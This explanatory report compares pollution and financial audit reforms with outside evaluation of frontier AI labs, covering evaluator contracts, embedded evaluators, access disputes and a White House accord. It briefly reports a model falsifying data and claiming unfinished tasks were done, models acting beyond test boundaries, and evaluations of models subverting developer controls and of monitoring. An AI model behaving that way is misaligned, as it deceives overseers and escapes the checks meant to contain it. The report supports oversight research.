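Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the usual system. Nobody had told the auditors to expect this, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

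### Readings just below the limit

The table shows the share of pollution readings above the legal limit, calculated from the researchers' estimates for all pollutants.

| | According to auditors | According to re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 15.5% | 44.3% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed system | 33.1% | 38.5% | 5.4 points |

Under the usual system, auditors hid about two-thirds of violations. The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

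The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Under the usual system, auditors reported particle emissions from boiler chimneys at 75% to 100% of the limit for 73% of plants. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. A reading slightly below the limit avoids a penalty and looks more believable than one far below it.

Some of the gap could have arisen without false reporting, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and plants could have run more cleanly on the day. But auditors under the reformed system also arranged their visits in advance, and most of the gap disappeared there.

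The improvement did not depend on finding better auditors either. Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed terms. On a more direct measure, the auditor's reading minus the re-check, the effect within firms was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

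### Cleaner water from the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured again in both groups. It was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the research centre with which the economists are affiliated, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

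The size of the effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution was only 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to prefer the uncapped figure, because those plants had a history of violations and their other readings were also high.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Accurate audits reduced pollution mainly at the plants that polluted most, which the board was most likely to punish. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board issued a closure warning or disconnected the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

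The researchers tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They call these numbers "far from definitive".

### When lying pays

A simple inequality shows why an auditor might lie. It is an illustration with invented amounts, not a calculation from the study. A false clean report pays when:

added chance of losing the client by telling the truth × the client's future value > chance of getting caught × penalty

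Suppose an honest but unfavorable report makes an auditor 50 percentage points more likely to lose a client worth $100,000 in future fees. Lying then saves the auditor $50,000 on average. If the chance of getting caught is 2% and the penalty is $500,000, lying costs $10,000 on average, so the auditor gains $40,000 on average by lying.

| | Expected gain from lying | Expected penalty | Does lying pay? |
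|---|---|---|---|
| Client picks the auditor, few checks | 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000 | 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000 | Yes |
| Random assignment only | 0 × $100,000 = $0 | 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000 | No |
| Re-checks only | 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000 | 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000 | No |

Random assignment removes the gain from lying, because the plant doesn't choose its auditor and so can't drop one for being honest. Re-checks raise the chance of getting caught, and in this example lying is unprofitable once that chance exceeds 10%.

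Duflo and colleagues explain why each change is weaker alone, although either looks sufficient in the table. A plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose. If the chance of getting caught is 2%, any bribe above $10,000 outweighs the expected penalty. At 20%, the plant would have to offer more than $100,000. Re-checks alone are weaker because a reputation for leniency attracts other clients. If that reputation raised the business at stake to $300,000, lying would be worth $150,000 to the auditor and would again be profitable despite the re-checks.

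The fee also matters, because an auditor who is paid less than the measurements cost loses money by doing the job properly, even if no client punishes honesty.

The same reasoning applies to audits of AI companies. Paying auditors before they report, as pymetrics did, means they can't lose that fee over their findings, but they could still lose future work. FTI criticised X even though X could replace it, so financial incentives don't always determine what auditors report. Auditors may also care about their reputation or want to tell the truth.

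The experiment tested the reforms as a package because the sample was too small to test them separately, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. There is weaker evidence for two of them. Auditors' readings under the reformed system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. At plants under the usual system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-checked another of their clients, presumably because they expected more re-checks.

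### Gujarat after the experiment

In January 2015 the board issued new guidelines that required random assignment of auditors and checks on their work, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State*. J-PAL explains that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant, and that companies pay a fixed price.

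Some problems remained after the reform. In 2022 the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national auditor, published a review of 26 of these audits from 2017 to 2019, at power stations, refineries and other plants. *Other important issues* reports that only six assessed the total amount of air pollution a plant emitted, and five of those six calculated it incorrectly. Some readings in the audits did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' automatic monitors. The board had not asked the auditors about the missing totals, and it did not publish the audits.

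The state government replied that the law limits the concentration of pollutants, not the total amount, so the missing totals may reflect a disagreement about what an audit should cover. The mismatched readings are more worrying, because re-checks are supposed to catch them. The board also had too few people to follow up. In 2018 the state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts, although the number of plants the board supervised had grown.

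India adopted national rules in August 2025 that also assign auditors at random. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, provided the official gives written reasons and a senior colleague approves. In *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, two law students argue that this makes the audits merely advisory. The override is a sensible precaution against corrupt auditors, but an official could also use it to protect a polluter. The rules do not require anyone to publish the audits, so outsiders would find it hard to tell which purpose an override served.

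### American accounting after Enron

The United States chose a different remedy after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned consulting fees from it as well as audit fees. As Raji and colleagues note, many people blame those fees and Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client. In terms of the inequality, the consulting work made the client more valuable, so Andersen had more to lose by reporting honestly.

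A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Auditing and Its Regulators*. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had stopped auditing public companies. Having so much to lose did not prevent the failure, and a large penalty deters little if people do not expect to get caught.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It changed the auditing of listed companies in several ways.

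- **A regulator for auditors:** the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects auditors' work and can punish them. This ended more than a century of self-regulation, according to the accounting firm EY (2017).
- **A different client inside the company:** a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, as the Center for Audit Quality (2021) explains.
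- **Fewer other services:** an auditor may not sell certain kinds of non-audit work to a company it audits.
- **Rotation of people:** the partner in charge of an audit must change every five years, where the limit had been seven. The firm itself can stay.
- **Records:** auditors must keep their working papers for at least seven years, a response to Andersen's shredding of Enron documents, according to a Pressbooks textbook.

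Under the act, companies still pay their own auditors. The PCAOB's *Sarbanes-Oxley and the Post-Enron Environment*, a 2005 speech, describes "the ultimate conflict" in which auditors owe duties to the public but management hires and pays them. Putting independent directors in charge reduces the managers' influence, but the directors still spend the company's money and can replace the auditor. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

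Sarbanes-Oxley therefore relies largely on raising the chance that a bad auditor gets caught, and some evidence suggests this works. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors subject to PCAOB inspections did better work than auditors, mostly abroad, whom the PCAOB could not inspect. In another, the inspections drove weaker auditors out of the market. Neither study assigned auditors at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the results.

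Evidence also supports the ban on selling other services. Financial auditors did worse work when their clients were willing to buy such services from them later. The evidence for rotating partners is weaker. One study found few benefits, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a new partner took over. A new partner notices things the previous one missed, but also needs time to learn the business.

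### What Raji and colleagues propose for AI

Leniency towards paying clients also occurs outside Gujarat and Enron. Car owners who can choose their emissions tester tend to avoid testers who fail cars. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before.

Even so, the audited company chooses and pays a private auditor in six of the ten US third-party audit systems that Raji and colleagues examined, which covered such things as toys, organic food and nursing homes. In the other four, a regulator selects the auditors, who are public officials. All six private systems require auditors to be accredited, so an incompetent or dishonest one can lose the right to work. AI auditing had no comparable requirement when Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022.

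They recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also propose an oversight board, modelled on the PCAOB, that could set standards, discipline auditors and ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Current proposals for frontier AI differ in how much of this they include.

Several of their other suggestions address problems that random assignment would not. A public register of audit summaries would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result or, as HireVue did, control who may quote the report. A national system for reporting incidents could help regulators decide which products to audit. Auditors should also get precise questions, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular section of the Fair Housing Act, rather than vague ones like "Is there bias?"

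They acknowledge that their evidence is selective and comes from many fields. They also warn that these features may depend on one another. For example, access to a company's records may be of little use if the auditor is not independent.

### Pollution is easier to measure than most AI risks

A pollution reading has a unit, an accepted method and a legal limit, so the engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure the same chemical again at the same pipe and see whether the auditor had told the truth.

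Some AI audits could work similarly. Anyone with the applicants' records can recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio and compare it with the four-fifths guideline. A city could assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat one audit in five.

It would be much harder to re-check whether a platform has done enough to protect elections, or whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. Two honest experts may disagree about either. Even food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time, according to a study that Raji and colleagues cite. Training and peer review made the inspectors more consistent, so some of this disagreement is avoidable. But until experts agree on a method, paying auditors for accuracy could reward them more for guessing what the second team will say than for reporting an unusual danger.

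Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and the plants were much alike. An auditor may need months to understand a large AI system, so a regulator would probably have to assign auditors for several years at a time, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for other complex industries. If only a few firms can do the work, each may also hope to sell other services to the same company later. The regulator would then need the American ban on such services as well as random assignment.

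Finally, Gujarat's board could disconnect a polluter's electricity. Even if New York City copied all four of Gujarat's changes, it would still have no power under Local Law 144 to stop an employer from using a biased tool.

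## OpenAI's outside evaluators: who controls access and publication

Unlike the plants in Gujarat, which had to admit auditors assigned by lottery, OpenAI chooses its outside evaluators, decides what they may see, and can stop them from publishing some of their findings. This arrangement is unusually easy to examine because OpenAI has disclosed parts of its contracts and several evaluators have described their own terms.

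### What evaluators signed in 2025

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test its most advanced models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains the arrangement and reproduces parts of the contracts. OpenAI calls these excerpts illustrative, so evaluators may have signed different terms.

Evaluators had to keep secret nearly everything they learned about OpenAI's business, products and research. Confidential information also included their own results and the terms of the contract, so they could not freely tell readers what they had agreed to. The duty did not cover information that was already public or that the evaluator had obtained legitimately elsewhere. In one excerpt, the duty ended after two years, except for trade secrets.

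OpenAI says confidentiality lets it share material it would otherwise withhold. Some organisations that tested GPT-5 received versions with fewer safeguards, so they could test what the model could do without those safeguards. Others could read the model's written reasoning. A company is unlikely to give such material to people who are free to pass it on.

Evaluators could publish research based on their work if the purpose was not commercial and OpenAI approved the text in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors. But the approval clause doesn't limit the grounds for refusal, so it would also let OpenAI block a report because it disliked the conclusion.

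Some unflattering findings have become public. In November 2025 Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data and pretended to have finished tasks. Apollo also concluded that the model probably could not cause a catastrophe in this way.

The excerpts are stricter about models that OpenAI has not released by the evaluator's planned publication date, including models that only OpenAI's own staff use. Anything an evaluator discovers by using such a model is confidential. If an evaluator finds a serious danger and OpenAI releases the model anyway, the evaluator can ask to publish. If OpenAI abandons the model because of the finding, the report stays secret unless OpenAI agrees otherwise, so the public would hear least about the evaluations that had the most influence.

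OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It promises that "no payment is ever contingent on the results". The contract between pymetrics and its auditors had the same safeguard, and the EU's Digital Services Act also includes it.

The research organisation METR, which had earlier denied being an auditor of GPT-4, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. At the top of its report, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text (METR, 2026). Lawyers can check a report for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why staff responsible for a company's public image should have to approve an outsider's findings about it.

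Outside advice has sometimes changed OpenAI's work. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become if someone retrained it to help with biological or computer attacks. OpenAI asked outsiders to review these tests and changed the tests in response. It then published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. Google never promised its advisory council anything similar. But the reviewers advised only on the tests, and OpenAI still decided what to do with the results.

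### A promise of employee-like access

Outside evaluators often had little time, and some had no access at all before a release. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that testing the finished model was not enough anyway. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began during internal tests. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and an evaluator who receives only the finished model can't examine those.

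As a remedy, Apollo proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as employees. Anthropic had already promised to admit them. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

This was a large promise, because employees can ask colleagues what worries them, follow internal discussions and look for problems that nobody has listed. An evaluator with a fixed set of files can answer the questions in the contract but may never discover better ones.

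Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix any problems before evaluators published them. This is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, as long as the delay has a limit. The pymetrics auditors had allowed 30 days for the same purpose.

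Apollo Research welcomed the promises but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. Two months later, Apollo was arguing with OpenAI about access.

### Three dismissals

Before the programme began, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October there were reports that the case involved material shared with an outside safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

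OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 9 October. It accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also reports Korbak's account. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details.

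Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

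OpenAI and Korbak may be describing the same conduct. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something that company rules forbid. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because OpenAI has not said which information was involved or which rule applied. Only Korbak is reported to have linked his dismissal to METR, so the other two cases may differ.

The dismissals matter for outside evaluation even if OpenAI was right. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and an employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs will probably be more careful about what to say. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access.

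### Four organisations and four tasks

OpenAI announced the first embedded evaluators on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organisations.

- Apollo Research would investigate whether models try to undermine the controls that their developers place on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI had also provisionally agreed to a second METR study, of its monitoring systems.
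- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, would review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, would help monitor and correct training runs.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. OpenAI wrote that its own researchers would be the main audience for Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire would also publish some of what it learned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Helping a developer repair its models is useful, but a firm can't be very independent when assessing a training run it helped correct.

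OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, in which six companies agreed to hire outside auditors. OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz praised the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the programme fell short of what Altman had promised.

Other researchers agreed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where much informal discussion takes place. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

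OpenAI also has a security reason for caution. In August OpenAI (2026) had disclosed incidents at two outside testing organisations in which its models acted beyond the boundaries of the tests. It attributed the incidents to how the tests were set up, combined with the models' growing abilities. This is a good argument for making evaluators work on OpenAI's premises and equipment, but a weak one for restricting which employees they may talk to.

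### What Apollo and Transluce agreed to

Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in the most detail.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, according to OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs and safety documents |
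| Talking to employees | Employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and others on request | Not mentioned in its published terms |
| Redactions | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unreleased models | OpenAI promised access to some | Access to at least one, but no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
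| Explaining the limits | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row is the clearest improvement on the 2025 excerpts, which made the terms of the contract confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. If OpenAI removes the evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can tell readers that it did so and how much this weakens the published case. Readers therefore don't have to assume that Apollo found no problems with a subject the report leaves out.

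OpenAI's power over the text is also narrower than in 2025. According to the statement Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not to remove a finding because it makes OpenAI look bad. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce has editorial control apart from its two publication restrictions. Much still depends on what counts as confidential, because most embarrassing facts about a company's internal work are also non-public.

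If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken employees. But it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish testimony against it, and an employee's account is often most valuable when no document records the problem.

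If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a manager's mistake in confidence is therefore unlikely to contact Apollo. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, which helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for.

Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to work on its premises, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its protocols for embedded assessments also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Some vetting is sensible because these people will handle valuable secrets, but it could also let a company reject a known critic by citing security. Neither OpenAI nor Transluce has reported this happening.

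The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction on Transluce, because the case for embedded evaluators rested largely on dangers that arise before release. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. Its full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay OpenAI's releases. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

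In Bovens's terms, OpenAI has two audiences for the report. The committee receives the full version and can act on it, but most of its known members are OpenAI directors. The public, which is independent of the company, receives an edited version.

### "One part of one model's training"

The dispute over Apollo's access became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI read the agreement to mean that the "full scope" of Apollo's work was "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes the post and the replies.

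Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that OpenAI had intended to give Apollo. He was also disappointed by what he called an "attempt to influence decision making" during the discussions. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety, a comment that did not address how much Apollo could see.

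The disagreement is partly about what "full" and "initial" mean. OpenAI had announced that Apollo's work would have two stages, so a narrow start could be consistent with a wider assessment later. But OpenAI had also promised several kinds of access in the first stage, including unreleased models, saved versions from different points in training, evaluation results and monitoring systems. If its offer covers only part of one model's training, it is hard to reconcile with that list, even as a first stage.

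Apollo had agreed to assess four claims.

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their controls.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about it, OpenAI would be able to detect that.

Each is a claim that something is absent or that a safeguard is reliable. One clear counterexample can refute such a claim, but supporting it takes broad evidence. Suppose a company trains a model in ten stages, two of which reward the wrong behaviour. An evaluator who examines one stage, chosen at random, has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the company chooses the stage, that chance may be higher, even if the company isn't trying to hide anything, because people tend to show the work they understand best.

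A narrow assessment can therefore be useful when it finds a fault, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Records from part of one model's training would also provide almost no evidence about the third claim, which concerns how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo, describing the access on offer as "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

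Apollo can't have been wholly surprised, since it had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It signed anyway, presumably because some access was better than none and it hoped for more later. Von Arx and Mowshowitz had criticised the programme as too narrow before the dispute began.

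The two sides were still negotiating on 5 December. Apollo could not make OpenAI widen the assessment, but its right to discuss the limits let it object while there was still time to change them. Axon's ethics board, by contrast, could not tell the public about its vote on armed drones until Axon revealed the project. The dispute is also awkward for OpenAI's position on regulation. Faisal reports that the company has resisted oversight led by public bodies, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models and that companies can host outside evaluators instead.

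### Dependence without payment

Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot. OpenAI covers only computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments either, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

In Gujarat, auditors had a financial reason to file false reports, because an honest report could lose them a client's future fees. An evaluator that refuses payment avoids that pressure but still has a reason to please the company, because it could lose future access. Access may matter more to the evaluator than money, since it can't do the work it exists to do without it.

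Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The six-week pilot ends in January, and the two sides plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details. Transluce may therefore be writing its report on OpenAI while negotiating the next assessment with the company. There is no sign that this will make Transluce lenient, and it has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But a harsh report could hurt its position in those negotiations, even though neither side is paying the other.

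Money is also easier to replace than access. A donor, a government or a central fund like Gujarat's can pay an evaluator, but none of them can give the evaluator OpenAI's training records unless OpenAI agrees or a law compels it to. METR has assessed models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without their involvement, because anyone can download those models. When a model is closed, outsiders can test the public product but can't examine what happens inside the company.

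By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in established industries. Apollo generally asks its clients for a market rate, but it refuses any fee that depends on the result and does not accept separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not work on its evaluation.

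Both policies are defensible, because an evaluator that charges can afford more staff and depends less on donors, while one that doesn't charge has less money to lose by reporting bad news. Apollo, which usually charges, was the one that publicly accused OpenAI of narrowing its work, but one case isn't enough to tell which policy is better.

A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on the company, as long as the company could not then replace them. The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors this right but lets platforms choose their auditors. OpenAI's evaluators have no legal right of access and no protection against being replaced.

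### What METR learned inside Anthropic

The best argument for accepting such terms is that evaluators can learn things nobody else outside the company could. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Such a speedup matters for safety because a company whose AI helps build better AI may improve its systems faster than anyone can test them.

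METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews. It also studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, an index that combines scores from many tests, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

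The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, meaning that a year's progress equalled 13 to 35 months at the earlier pace. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

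Outsiders could have calculated some of this from published test scores, but they could not have compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

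METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators showed a speed-up of a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was not false, but it implied more certainty than Anthropic had.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic was using at the time. Companies usually decide for themselves whether a model has crossed such a threshold, so it is valuable that an outside reviewer who had read the confidential evidence could disagree in public.

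Readers still have to trust METR for most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, and a serious one for anyone worried about the speed of AI development. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

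The finding was also not very damaging to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic could accept a report that supported his warning more easily than one that found a serious fault in its safeguards. The assessment shows that embedded evaluators can produce important findings under a company's terms, but it is a weak test of whether a company would let them publish something it badly wanted to hide.

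METR's report reached people who could impose consequences. NPR reported that the findings had raised concern about companies using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously and had led to calls for new regulation. METR could not require Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic postponed its next large training run at the end of November, but Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, so it would be a mistake to credit the report without more evidence.

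The link between an outside finding and a change of conduct is closer at OpenAI. Earlier in the autumn, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. METR reported in October that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI has since started to monitor every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It may have planned to do so anyway, but outsiders could not have asked whether it had without METR's report, which needed OpenAI's permission.

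## The White House accord and rival designs for AI audits

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted METR voluntarily. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, they and four other American companies, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, jointly promised to use outside auditors. The six companies' leaders signed it, as did President Donald Trump. Reports from December list SpaceX instead of xAI because Elon Musk's rocket company had bought his AI company earlier in the year.

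The accord covers today's AI as well as future systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

### Four layers

The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report that follows the accord's wording closely, each company must set up "four layers of controls and audits".

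1. Internal controls: the company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team: employees check that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and that the company fixes any problems.
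3. An outside reviewer: an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same question separately.
4. A board committee: an "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors. It must ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer goes further than anything Google or Axon promised their advisers, because it requires a committee with authority to receive the findings and ensure the company acts on them. But the committee belongs to the company, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the audit or explicitly empowers the committee to hold back a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has that power, but it sits under the OpenAI Foundation, and it is unclear whether it counts as a committee of the company's own board.

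The most important words in the accord may be "operating as intended", because the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company decides to check 1% of its AI agents' sessions for signs of hacking. If it does check 1%, the control is operating as intended, and an honest auditor could confirm this without considering whether 1% is enough. Europe's platform auditors mostly checked procedures in a similar way. An auditor under the accord could go further, but a company that wanted a narrow audit could cite the accord to justify one.

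### Deadlines for starting, none for finishing

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement.

| What each company should have | Due |
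|---|---|
| A team of employees who watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic internal rules that the safeguards must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A first check on compliance by a committee of independent directors (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

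The deadlines fall in an awkward order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor will presumably check. The board committee may also hold its first meeting before the auditor has found anything, since the auditor might have had only a month to work.

No date has been set for completing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the White House said the companies "will aim" to take these measures, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls should cover. The task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

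Four weeks is also a short time to hire an auditor on good terms. The auditors of pymetrics negotiated their terms before starting, but a company in a hurry could easily sign a narrow contract and promise to widen it later.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes that the consequences of missing a deadline are unclear.

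### The case for a voluntary start

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord to reporters as "a start," according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord's text allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

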